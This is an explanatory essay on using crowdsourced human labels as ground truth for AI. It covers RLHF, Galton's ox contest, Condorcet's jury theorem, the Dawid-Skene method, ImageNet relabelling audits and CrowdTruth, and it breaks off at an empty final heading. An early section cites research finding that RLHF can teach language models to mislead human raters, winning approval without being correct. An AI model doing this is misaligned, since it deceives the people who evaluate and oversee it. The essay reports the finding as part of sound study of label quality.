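# Crowdsourced human judgement as a definition of truth for AI outputs, and where it breaks down

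## Human judgement as evidence of correctness and as its definition

People who build AI systems often ask other people which outputs are right. They show an image, a comment or a pair of chatbot answers to several volunteers or paid workers, combine the replies, and treat the result as the correct answer. Developers then train models to reproduce these judgements, and testers grade models against them.

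Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia. One candidate answer is "Canberra", and the other is a fluent paragraph about Sydney, the country's largest city. Five people compare the two, three of them prefer the paragraph, and the team collecting the data records it as the better answer. Each of the five is a *rater*, a person who labels, scores or compares AI outputs or data, and each rater's verdict ("the second answer is better") is a *label*. The answers that a dataset or test treats as correct, however its makers obtained them, are its *ground truth*, so the ground truth in this dataset is the paragraph about Sydney, even though the capital is Canberra.

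Raters are too slow and expensive to score everything a model produces during training, so developers usually collect a batch of labels and train a second model on it. This *reward model* predicts which output raters would prefer, and the main model is then trained to produce outputs that it scores highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities. *Correctness* is whether an output is right. *Human approval* is whether raters accept or prefer it. The reward model's score is only a prediction of that approval. In the example, Canberra is correct, but raters chose Sydney by three votes to two, and a reward model trained on many such votes would probably favour Sydney as well.

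Correctness often depends on human opinion, although it looks like the only one of the three quantities that doesn't. Wen and colleagues note that it typically comes from experts working without a time limit, which makes it too expensive to collect at scale. In their reading task, three to five people with unlimited time determined the correct choice for each question, while the raters whose mistakes the study counted had three minutes. The study therefore treated one set of human judgements as the truth and another as fallible opinion. This leaves open whether the slower panel's judgements were better evidence of what the passage says or were what made an answer right.

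### The ox and the summary

The sentence "the raters' verdict is the correct answer" can mean two things. The evidence claim is that the verdict is a more or less reliable sign of a fact that could prove the raters wrong. The definition claim is that "correct" means whatever the raters accept, so nothing could prove them wrong.

The standard example of human judgement as evidence of correctness is a contest at a livestock show in Plymouth, which the statistician Francis Galton (1907) described in *Vox Populi*. Visitors paid sixpence a card to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Galton borrowed the cards, threw out thirteen that were defective or illegible, and ranked the remaining 787 guesses. He reported that the middle guess was 1207 lb and the ox weighed 1198 lb. In *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, Wallis (2014) went through Galton's papers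 and found small errors in both numbers. The middle guess was 1208 lb and the ox weighed 1197 lb, which is exactly the average of all the guesses.

The result may not generalise beyond cattle. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected at once that most of the competitors were probably butchers, farmers and others who judged the weight of animals for a living.

Galton himself cared less about the crowd's accuracy than later readers have. His main point, he wrote in a follow-up letter, *Ballot Box* (1907), was that a crowd's verdict has to be the median, since a majority would reject every other figure as too high or too low. The median is therefore the crowd's verdict by definition, and no weighing could show otherwise. Weighing could show whether the verdict was correct, and the median turned out to be 11 lb too high.

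An early OpenAI paper on training language models with human labels states the definition claim most clearly. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to continue stories in a given tone and to summarise articles. They wanted to reach "complex tasks defined only by human judgment", by which they meant tasks where asking humans is the only way to tell a good result from a bad one. These are different ideas, because people can be wrong about which results are good if asking them is only a way to find out, but not if their judgement defines the task. The mathematics can't settle which reading is right, because developers fit the same reward model to the same choices either way. The wording was still in use in 2023, when *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* described the underlying task as one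 that human judgements define.

### What speaks for the definition claim

Ziegler and colleagues had good reasons for their wording. Nobody has written down what makes a summary good, and the automatic scores used instead can fail badly. Wen and colleagues cite a model that learned to score well on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, by producing summaries that people could barely read. Careful judges also disagree. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired raters 46% of the time on one set of summaries and 38% on the tone of a story. Such low agreement makes it hard to insist that each set of four had a single right answer.

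Another reason to define correctness by human judgement is the purpose of the output. A summary is written for its readers, so if they find it useless, no hidden standard can make it good. Finally, experts are scarce, and there is usually no better source than raters. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that nobody would need raters if the truth were available for every item.

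The last of these reasons is the weakest. Scarcity explains why developers make do with ordinary raters, but it doesn't make those raters' judgements correct by definition. If the scale at Plymouth had broken, the ox's weight would still not have depended on the crowd's guesses. The appeal to the reader is much stronger, but a reader also wants the summary to match the article, and can't tell whether it does without reading the article. Ziegler and colleagues told their raters to penalise inaccuracy, which only makes sense if a summary can be inaccurate whatever the raters think of it. They also warned that testing a model with the same pool of raters who trained it shows that the model has fitted their judgements, but not that those judgements capture what the developers care about.

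A single task can have one part where human approval might define correctness and another where approval can only estimate it, and which part is which depends on the question.

### Four kinds of question

The weight of an ox, the answer to a sum and the behaviour of a computer program on a given input are *checkable facts*. They don't depend on a rater's impression, so a vote can only estimate them. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski quotes the columnist Marilyn vos Savant's remark that "math answers aren't determined by votes".

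Human judgement does define the answer for *conventions*. A word means what its speakers use it to mean, and a banknote is money because people take it as money. In *Acceptance-Dependence*, Hindriks uses the title term for a class of concepts that includes money and being constitutional. But the judgement that defines a convention belongs to a whole community or its institutions, and a panel of raters is only a sample. Canberra is the capital of Australia because Australians made it so, and it would still be the capital if five raters on a labelling platform chose Sydney. A convention also doesn't settle how its terms apply. Usage decides what "strawberry" means, but a rater who gives that label to a photograph of a tree has made a mistake, even if, as Harvey and colleagues observe, nobody knows which species the tree is.

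Human judgement works best as a definition of correctness in *matters of taste or value*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Sentimentalism* gives being disgusting as an example of a property that depends on people's responses in a way that shape does not. If everyone who tries a dish under ordinary conditions finds it disgusting, it would be odd to say they are all wrong. But the response has to come from the right people. A rater's choice between two poems settles which one that rater prefers, but it is only an estimate, possibly a poor one, of what a chatbot's eventual users will prefer.

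*Predictions* at first resemble matters of taste because raters have nothing to check them against. Galton's competitors were making a prediction, since the ox was still alive when they filled in their cards. Raters face the same problem with an untested research idea or a move in an unfinished game, such as Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. An *outcome check* resolves this by testing the output against what happens. Until then, raters can estimate the answer, but their agreement doesn't define it.

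Real labelling tasks often mix these kinds without anyone noticing. Kucharski describes a dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments that researchers had people tag with emotions. One comment reads "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Five raters gave five different answers, including "excitement and joy", "gratitude", and "approval and relief". Approval was the only tag that two raters shared, so it became the recorded emotion, although the other three had not chosen it. Whether that tag is correct depends on what the raters were being asked. If the question is what the writer felt, they were estimating a fact that the writer could have supplied. If the question is how the comment strikes readers, the five reactions together are the answer, and the recorded tag leaves out most of them.

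### Truth as what judges agree on

Philosophers have defended general versions of the claim that human judgement defines correctness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) begins its account with the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1878 equated truth with "the opinion which is fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". A century later, Richard Rorty suggested, in terms he admitted were provocative, that truth is no more than what our peers will let us get away with saying.

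One objection is that peers can agree and be wrong, as when three of the five raters in the invented example accept Sydney. Critics of Rorty say that he confuses a claim's being justified by an audience's standards with its being true. Peirce's version is less vulnerable to this objection because he had in mind inquiry that continues indefinitely, and he later made it explicit that no actual state of satisfaction was enough. For some years, Hilary Putnam held a similar view, that a true statement is one people would be warranted in asserting under ideal conditions. Replacing actual judges with ideal ones answers the objection, but it also makes the theory impossible to apply to a dataset. Putnam gave up this view in the 1990s, partly because he saw no way to establish what the ideal conditions are, or whether they hold, without arguing in a circle or claiming a view from outside all human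 viewpoints.

A further difficulty is what Peirce called buried secrets, statements that seem true or false though no inquiry will ever settle them. The ox's live weight on the morning of the show may be one, if nobody wrote it down. Some later pragmatists, including Cheryl Misak, describe what speakers commit themselves to when they call something true, rather than defining truth. That may well be the best form of the view, but it does not support a developer's claim that the vote makes the answer correct.

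A narrower idea does better, because it concerns some properties and leaves others alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* sets out the version of the British philosopher Crispin Wright. It starts from a puzzle in Plato's *Euthyphro*, where both speakers accept that the gods love whatever is pious. They differ over whether the gods love it because it is pious, or whether it is pious because the gods love it. Wright puts the general case like this:

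If suitable conditions hold, then: x is F if and only if a person S judges that x is F.

The formula can hold for two opposite reasons. S's judgements may determine which things are F, or they may track a fact that doesn't depend on them. Wright thinks that judgements made in ordinary daylight, with normal eyesight and proper attention, determine what is red. Such judgements only track what is square, since anyone can measure the sides and angles, and the measurement takes priority if it disagrees with how the thing looks.

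Wright's restrictions on the "suitable conditions" matter most for raters. The conditions must not assume the answer in advance, and they must not amount to "whatever it takes to get it right", because then the formula would be trivially true of everything, including the weight of an ox. Likewise, saying that the right label is the one ideal raters would give is empty if "ideal" means "never wrong". The claim has content if "ideal" means something definite, such as a fluent reader with the whole passage and no time limit. Whether such readers are right about what the passage says is still an empirical question, but their response may be all that determines whether the passage is moving. Wright classes moral values with neither colour nor shape, so it would be rash to assume that every question of value works like "red".

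### Ground truths as human constructions

The claim that human judgement defines correctness seemed to gain new support at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position* that every ground truth is a human construction, not an objective truth. People choose the instruments, categories and experts, and different choices would have produced a different ground truth for the same problem.

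One of their examples is a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. When the researchers regrouped the same pixels into 5 broader classes, a newly trained model reached 92%. Högberg and colleagues hold that nobody can say which ground truth is right without knowing what it is for. This seems correct for categories, since 14 terrain types may be more useful than 5 to someone landing a rover, but they aren't a truer description of the surface.

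Other examples of theirs point the opposite way. A catalogue of Martian craters counted a crater as "fresh" only if there were images of the site from before and after the impact. As a result, the authors say, some "genuinely fresh" craters are probably labelled "not fresh". Calling those craters "genuinely fresh" assumes a fact about when they formed, which the catalogue's definition does not supply. They also discuss a widely used dataset of mushrooms whose makers put species of unknown edibility in the poisonous class and kept no record of which ones they were. They ask whether this could have introduced errors. It could have only if some of those mushrooms are safe to eat despite being labelled poisonous.

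People construct the question and the categories and record the answer, but the recorded answer can therefore still be false under those categories. Galton's figure of 1198 lb for the weight of the ox was a human record, printed in *Nature*, and writers on the wisdom of crowds repeated it for a century. Wallis found the organiser's letter, which gives 10 hundredweight, 2 quarters and 21 pounds, or 1197 lb. The letter is also a human record, as a defender of the stronger reading could point out, and nobody can weigh the ox again, but the only reason to prefer the letter is that it is better evidence of what the ox weighed.

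Högberg and colleagues also argue that the expert cannot be a neutral sensor, because radiologists differ from one another and from their own earlier readings of the same image. This is a good reason not to trust any one expert completely, but a poor reason to deny that there is a correct answer. If one radiologist calls a tumour malignant and another calls it benign, at least one of them is wrong. Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on denying that there is a correct answer, is that dataset makers should document their choices, build several ground truths for a problem and compare the results. Yang (2026), in *Negative Ontology of True Target for Machine Learning*, goes further and assumes that no true target objectively exists as something universally accessible.

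Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed ten researchers from labelling teams, offer a more workable position. They accept that the truth may be unknown or contested, and that some items may have no single right answer. They still treat labelling as measurement, so one can ask whether any set of labels is reliable (would a repeat give the same result?) and valid (is the result correct?). Labelling teams mostly check how far their raters agree. Agreement is evidence about reliability, but raters can also agree because they have all misread the instructions in the same way or started from the same false assumption. This is a *shared error*, and adding more raters of the same kind does not remove it.

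## Turning many labels into one answer

Most labelling jobs follow a similar procedure. The organisers write instructions, collect the items and send each one to several raters, who work separately. They also hide *test questions* among the items, whose answers they already know, and drop raters who get too many wrong. They then take the most common label for each item and publish it as the ground truth.

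In *Crowdsourcing scoring of immunohistochemistry images* (2016), online workers looked at images of cancer tissue with cell nuclei stained brown or blue, estimated the share of nuclei that were brown, and chose one of four grades. Pathologists had labelled 250 images to serve as test questions, which workers answered in a quiz and during the job. Such questions are good for catching people who click at random. They catch careful people's mistakes only if they include the images that careful people get wrong, and someone must first label those images correctly.

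A final vote turns the raters' opinions into ground truth. The most common label does not need a majority to win. For example, the Reddit comment that Kucharski describes became an example of "approval" with two votes out of five. With two possible labels and an odd number of raters, one label always gets a majority, and a theorem gives the probability that the majority is right in that case.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

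The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published the theorem in 1785. It concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability p of choosing the correct answer and that voters err independently, so learning that one voter was wrong doesn't make it more likely that another was. If p is above one half, each extra pair of voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and that probability approaches certainty as the group grows.

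Take five raters who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right when three, four or all five of them are. The probability that three particular raters are right and the other two wrong is 0.7³ × 0.3², and there are ten ways to pick the three. Adding the cases together gives

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

The majority vote of five mediocre raters is therefore about as accurate as one fairly good rater. But when raters do worse than chance, taking a majority vote lowers accuracy further. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five is right about 32% of the time, and a larger panel does even worse.

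### When raters make the same mistakes

Suppose instead that on 30% of the items all the raters give the same answer, perhaps because the instructions misled them all in the same way, and that this answer is right 70% of the time. On the other items they err independently, as before. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall, so scoring the raters one at a time would not reveal the change. But the majority of five is now right only 0.7 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 80% of the time. Adding raters improves only the first term, so no panel can exceed 0.7 + 0.21 = 91%.

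| Number of raters | Each right 70%, independent | Each right 40%, independent | Each right 70%, same answer on 30% of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 80% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% | 86% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% | 91% |

The shared errors lower the majority's accuracy modestly, from 84% to 80%, but they make unanimous verdicts much less reliable. When five raters err independently, all five agree on about 17% of items and are wrong on only 1.4% of those. With the shared errors, they agree on 42% of items and are wrong on 22% of those, while the majority is wrong on 19% of the items that split the panel. An organiser who accepted the unanimous labels and rechecked only the disputed ones would therefore leave the less accurate labels unchecked.

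Raters who vote independently can also share an error if some items mislead most people. For example, a dataset might have two thirds easy items, which each rater gets right 90% of the time, and one third deceptive items, which each rater gets right only 30% of the time. Each rater's overall accuracy is again 70%. A majority of five is right about 72% of the time, hardly better than one rater. A very large panel gets nearly every easy item right and nearly every deceptive one wrong, so its accuracy falls to about 67%, which is worse than a single rater's.

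### The Dawid-Skene method

Simple voting counts every rater equally. Organisers would like to give good raters more weight, but they can't tell who is good without the correct answers, which are what they hired the raters to supply. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, offered a way round this for patient records, in which many of the entries are subject to error. Their method estimates the raters' error rates and the hidden true labels in turn:

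1. Take the majority label for each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each rater's labels with that guess. This produces a table for each rater, the *confusion matrix*, of how often the rater gives each label when the truth is "dog", when it is "wolf", and so on.
3. Use the tables to revise the guess. For each possible truth, multiply how common it is by the probability that every rater would then have given the label they did. The truth with the highest product becomes the most probable one for that item.
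4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

*CrowdAgent* (2025), a paper on an automated labelling system, calls step 3 the expectation step and step 2 the maximisation step, hence the name "EM". Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure".

The tables record more about each rater than a single score would. A rater who answers "dog" to everything labels every dog correctly, but is just as likely to give that answer when the picture shows something else, so the vote cancels out of the product. A rater who often misses wolves but never reports one that isn't there has little influence when answering "dog" and a great deal when answering "wolf". In a simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), raters missed true matches more often than they reported false ones. With three raters per item, majority vote recovered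 79.4% of the true labels and Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1%. Two of the twelve simulated raters were adversarial, which favoured Dawid-Skene because it can discount them. In a version without adversarial raters, its lead shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points.

The multiplication in step 3 is valid only if raters err independently given the true class. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) states this assumption as a formula, then applies the method to two AI classifiers instead of human raters. The assumption is at least as doubtful for AI classifiers as for people, because language models learn from much the same text.

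When raters share a mistake, the method can mark the one accurate rater as unreliable. Two desert snakes, the Saharan horned viper and the American sidewinder, look almost identical to non-experts. Suppose five people label 100 photographs, 60 of horned vipers and 40 of sidewinders. Four are novices who all mistake the same 20 sidewinders for horned vipers and label the other 80 photographs correctly. The fifth is an expert who labels all 100 correctly.

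The majority vote gives 80 vipers and 20 sidewinders. Measured against those labels, the novices appear to have made no errors, while the expert appears to have called 20 of the 80 vipers sidewinders. Step 3 then decides what a disputed photograph shows. For "viper", the product is 0.8 (the share of vipers) × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.2. For "sidewinder" it is zero, because no novice has ever called an apparent sidewinder a viper. The labels stay the same, so the procedure stops. It estimates the novices' accuracy at 100% and the expert's at 80%, exactly the reverse of the truth. If errors really were independent, four people would be very unlikely to make the same twenty mistakes, and the better explanation would be that the expert was wrong. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found a related effect in safety ratings, where the method treated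 a legitimate minority view as incompetence.

Items with known answers can help show which raters are wrong. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test for models that process sound and video, fixed the labels on a trusted subset and used each rater's errors there as the starting values for that rater's table. It also started the calculation with much more weight on its in-house experts. In the snake example, including a few of the difficult sidewinders among the trusted items would expose the novices' errors, but including only easy snakes would leave the result unchanged. The trusted labels in *VGGSounder* themselves came from five annotations each.

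### How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that researchers have used since 2009 to train and compare image-recognition models. Its best-known part covers 1,000 categories and has a validation set of 50,000 images, each with one label, for scoring models. Several teams have since relabelled the same images, which makes ImageNet's history unusually useful here.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how ImageNet's makers obtained its labels. They typed the name of a category from WordNet, a database of English words, into several image search engines. The photographs returned for "whippet", a slender racing dog, had "whippet" as their proposed label. The makers then showed these photographs to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, with a definition and a Wikipedia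 link, and asked which ones contained a whippet.

For ImageNet, at least ten workers voted on an initial sample of images in each category. The ImageNet team used those votes to calculate how much agreement they needed before trusting that an image belonged in the category. An image of a "Burmese cat" might need five workers, and one of a "cat" far fewer. A poster from ImageNet (2009) shows ten workers' votes on a few pictures, one of which got eight yeses, another three and another none. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), about 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part.

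Russakovsky and colleagues, who helped build ImageNet, checked 1,500 of its images by hand and found 5 errors, a precision of 99.7%. Later audits estimated that between 6% and 16% of the labels were wrong. Chance can't explain the gap, since at an error rate of 12% a sample of 1,500 should have contained about 180 errors.

The question the workers were asked probably explains much of this. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, point out that workers saw one proposed label and said whether it fitted, without choosing between labels or knowing what the other categories were. Such a question encourages people to say yes. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and a non-expert who sees a terrier labelled as the wrong breed has little reason to object.

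To measure the effect, the team asked new raters the same kind of question about 10,000 of the images, but with many candidate labels for each image, one at a time. For nearly 40% of the images, raters accepted some other label at least as often as the official one. When raters had to choose among the candidates side by side, they chose far fewer labels. The original workers' *false positive rate*, the share of wrong labels that they accepted as correct, may therefore have been high even when they were paying attention. The 49,000 workers were diverse, but everyone who judged a given image answered the same leading question about a label that a search engine had supplied.

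### What the audits found

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) tried to fix the question put to raters. They collected alternative labels from six image models and showed five raters up to eight candidates at a time. Raters answered yes or no if they were 95% sure and "maybe" otherwise. The researchers combined the answers with the Dawid-Skene method. Because identifying animals often takes expertise, they counted the original ImageNet label as a sixth rater for animal images. Majority vote did somewhat worse than Dawid-Skene when they tested both against labels from computer vision experts. They ended with 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and discarded the other 3,163 images, which had no labels left.

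They sent only 24,889 of the 50,000 images to raters. They kept the original label on the rest without checking it, because all the models had agreed with it. This halved the work, and it would be safe if errors in the models and the labels were independent. But most of the models had been trained on ImageNet's own labels, so some shared errors probably survived.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) took a similar shortcut with ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged items with labels to which a model assigned a low probability, and five Mechanical Turk workers then compared the given label with the label the model predicted. If fewer than three workers supported the given label, the item counted as an error. The workers confirmed about half of the flags, which implies that at least 3.3% of labels were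 wrong on average across the ten sets.

For ImageNet the count was 2,916, or 6%, but the workers agreed on a single replacement for only 1,428 of those images. For 597 they thought both labels applied, and for 598 they reached no majority. The count therefore includes both labels that are plainly wrong and labels that are incomplete or disputed. Northcutt and colleagues concede that some corrections are mistaken even when all five workers agreed on them.

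The same study found that most of the mistakes followed a pattern. Models can learn such patterns, so shared errors matter more than careless ones. On images with wrong labels, larger models reproduced the original mistakes more often than smaller ones and were less accurate when scored against the corrected labels. A test that still used the old labels would have given the larger models higher scores on these images.

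In August 2026, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues released ReImageNet, a new set of labels for the whole validation set, in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They trained seven people instead of using an anonymous crowd. These annotators worked through related categories together, looked up species in reference sources and wrote a definition of each category before labelling anything. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the images fit more than one category.

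Good instructions and trained people weren't enough, contrary to what the team had expected. Hard cases kept turning up, so the team had to revise the definitions during the work. Some category names had never matched their pictures. For example, the images under "tiger cat" include striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. In an earlier trial on difficult images, the team showed its raters the cases where the AI model GPT-4o's answer differed from theirs. The raters adopted the model's answer or added it to their own in about half of these cases, and kept their own in the rest.

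*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared ReImageNet with the labels of Beyer and colleagues. It found that 11.1% of the original ImageNet labels are wrong according to ReImageNet, excluding images its raters were unsure about, and 15.7% are wrong according to the older labels. The two standards agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images, so only about 6% of the original labels are wrong by both. Some of the disagreement isn't error, because people differ over which objects in a crowded picture deserve a label.

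Guo also looked at the images that all 66 standard image classifiers in a set got "wrong". Of those with a clear verdict from ReImageNet, 61% had a wrong label and 39% had an acceptable one, so disagreement from every model did not prove a label wrong. Still, the common practice of building a hard test from the items that models fail can collect many wrong labels. In one such test, ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct answer in the key.

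### Raters checking raters

People judged the corrections in all of these audits. Someone who thinks human judgement defines correctness could therefore say that the audits replaced one panel's verdict with another's, and that nobody checked either verdict against a truth independent of human judgement.

One of the photographs shows why this is wrong. ImageNet labelled it a Saharan horned viper. Volkov and colleagues used a reverse image search rather than a vote to change the label to sidewinder. The search traced the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah, far from the Sahara. Where the photographer works is evidence about the snake that doesn't depend on how it looks to anyone, so the evidence would have been just as good if all seven raters had voted for the viper.

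Few images come with evidence like that. For most, the reason to trust ReImageNet over the original is that its raters could see the alternatives, had written definitions and took as long as they liked. These are good reasons to expect fewer errors, but they would be irrelevant if the first vote had determined which label was correct. The new raters could still share errors of their own. All seven have European backgrounds and none are wildlife experts, and Volkov and colleagues warn that a mistake in the shared table of definitions spreads to every image in the category. The raters could also see AI models' suggestions as they worked, which may have nudged them all in the same direction.

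### Fifteen practitioners and fifty web pages

Predictions allow a cleaner test because they can eventually be checked against what happened. In an *A/B test*, a company shows two versions of a web page to randomly chosen groups of visitors and measures which version leads to more purchases or sign-ups. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) asked 15 people with at least two years' experience of running such tests to look at both versions and pick the winner. All 50 tests had statistically significant results, and the original page had won half of them. The participants skipped any test they recognised.

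Individually, the 15 raters were right 48.5% of the time, slightly worse than a coin flip. Their majority answer was right on 24 of the 50 items. They did little better on the answers they felt most sure of, getting 49.3% right.

Dooskin attributes the majority's failure to shared error, but the score alone doesn't establish that. Even when raters are fully independent, majority voting lowers accuracy if each is right less than half the time. By Condorcet's arithmetic, 15 such raters who are each right 48.5% of the time would produce a correct majority about 45% of the time, or on 23 tests out of 50.

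The practitioners' agreement with one another is evidence that they shared errors. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. It averaged 0.53 between pairs of practitioners but was about zero between practitioners and the real results. People who were guessing would not have agreed so often. The practitioners were evidently applying the same professional ideas about what makes a page sell, and on these tests those ideas predicted the results no better than chance.

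Under a standard formula, n raters whose votes have a correlation of ρ carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent raters. Here ρ was 0.54, so the 15 practitioners were equivalent to 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.54) ≈ 1.8 independent raters. Adding more practitioners would have helped very little, because the formula never exceeds 1/ρ, or about 1.9.

Fifty tests are too few to rule out modest skill among the experts. Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells AI predictions of A/B tests, so it benefits if human experts look bad. But its own product had the same weakness. A panel of 16 votes from one AI model was equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.6 independent votes. Two different models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.74, but with the real results at only about 0.2. In a later trial, the panel's unanimous verdicts matched those of an earlier run on all 31 tests the two runs shared,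 but did slightly worse than chance at predicting the real results.

### When a majority is good evidence

A majority vote is good evidence only if the typical rater does better than chance on the item in question. Raters can be accurate on average across a dataset while most of them are wrong on a group of deceptive items, and voting makes the labels for those items worse. Where ordinary raters lack the knowledge, it is better to hire a few people who have it than a larger crowd. Volkov and colleagues cite a finding that, on closely related categories, one expert's label is better than the average of ten from a crowd.

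The raters' errors must also be reasonably independent, and keeping the raters apart doesn't ensure this. The same search result and leading question were enough to align the mistakes of ImageNet's workers, even without discussion. Organisers can reduce this problem by showing the alternatives side by side, including "none of these" as an option, and recruiting people with different training. The errors of Galton's competitors at Plymouth were reasonably independent, since nobody suggested a figure to them and some guessed too high while others guessed too low.

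To measure how far a particular crowd meets these conditions, the organisers need a random sample of items whose answers they can establish independently of the raters, such as from a result, a record or a more careful examination. Agreement among the raters can't measure this. The sample has to include items on which everyone agreed, because shared errors are hardest to see there. If the majority does well on the sample, the organisers can place some trust in its other verdicts on similar items. If the raters agree with one another far more than with the sample's answers, as the web-page experts did, the organisers should change the question or the raters before paying for more votes.

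## Disagreement that is not error, and answers that are not judgements

Suppose ten raters are asked whether 17 × 24 is more than 400 and whether a joke about a colleague's accent is offensive. Each question gets six yeses and four noes. The product is 408, so the four raters who said no were wrong, and six would have been wrong if the split had gone the other way. The four who said no about the joke may have understood the question and not found the joke offensive. If the organisers want to know how people react to the joke, a dataset that records only "offensive" leaves out the 6-to-4 split they set out to learn.

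Researchers call this kind of difference *human label variation*, but the split alone doesn't show that the raters differed in this way. One of the four might have missed the point of the joke, and another might have clicked at random. The wording of the question also matters, as it did for the Reddit comment. If the question asks whether the joke would offend most people in the office, a rater can be wrong.

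The choice of raters also affects the result. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on labelling from 2020 to 2025. One of these found that changing who was on the panel altered 14% of toxicity verdicts. Another found that raters were more likely to flag hate speech when it targeted their own racial group.

### Scoring raters, items and labels together

Majority vote and the Dawid-Skene method both assume that every item has one correct label. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty proposed the CrowdTruth method for cases where that assumption fails. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) sets out the second version of the method's formulas.

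Disagreement can come from a careless rater, an ambiguous item, or labels that overlap, such as "joy" and "excitement". CrowdTruth therefore scores raters, items and labels together, each from 0 to 1. Otherwise, raters could be unfairly blamed for disagreement over ambiguous items, and careless raters could make clear items look ambiguous.

Suppose three raters can tag a comment with any of "joy", "relief" and "anger". Ann ticks joy and relief, Ben ticks joy, and Cal ticks anger. CrowdTruth writes these answers as (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). It compares each pair by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for answers with nothing in common. Ann and Ben score 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, while Cal scores 0 with both. The comment's score is the average over the three pairs, about 0.24, which marks it as unclear.

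A rater's score is the product of two averages over all the items that person labelled. One measures agreement with each of the other raters individually, and the other measures agreement with everyone else's pooled answers. A label scores well if other raters tend to apply it to an item when one rater does. All scores start at 1, and the method repeatedly recalculates each kind, using the other scores as weights, until the scores settle. Cal's score drops if Cal also disagrees with everyone about clear comments, and this comment then starts to look clearer. The drop is smaller if Cal disagrees only about comments that divide everyone.

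Each comment gets a weighted share for every label instead of a single winning label. With equal weights, "joy" gets 2/3, or 0.67. If Cal's weight fell to 0.4 and the others stayed at 1, "joy" would get 2/2.4, or 0.83.

This works better for the joke than for the sum, because raters are scored entirely on agreement. In the earlier snake example, CrowdTruth's first round would give each of the four novices about 0.94 and the expert, who made no mistakes, only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Later rounds narrow the gap because disputed photographs count for less, but the expert still ranks last. Dumitrache and colleagues point out that the scores can also reveal groups of like-minded raters. With several experts on the panel, an organiser might notice two camps, but would still have to find out which one was right.

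### One shared truth or several

It would help to know in advance whether a task is more like the sum or more like the joke. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research and psychology for this purpose. In its basic form, the label that a rater gives an item on a particular occasion has four parts:

label = true answer for the item + difficulty of the item + the rater's lasting tendency + noise on the day.

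The sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" is difficult for everyone, because "that can talk" could describe the bird or the cage. A rater with little medical knowledge might consistently deny that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. A tired rater might accept in one session that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, and reject it in the next. The remedy is to rewrite the item in the first case, find a better-informed rater in the second, and ask again after a break in the third.

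The basic model has one true answer per item. An extended version lets the true answer differ between raters, as it might for hate speech or the sentiment of a review, and a diagnostic test compares how well the two versions fit the labels. If raters seem to share one true answer, combining their labels makes sense. Otherwise, it may be better to model each rater separately or keep the whole distribution of labels. Chew and colleagues applied the framework to a dataset in which several raters judged whether one sentence follows from another, and found evidence for every source of variation they had proposed.

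Such a test can describe how raters behave, but their behaviour is weaker evidence about whether the question has a single answer. Suppose a panel splits 6 to 4 over whether the Earth is more than a million years old, and everyone gives the same answer when asked again. The labels would look much like those from a panel whose members had different but stable reactions to the joke. The extended model could then give each side its own true answer. But the Earth's age doesn't vary with the rater, and the organisers know this from geology, not from the labels.

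### Answering for the client

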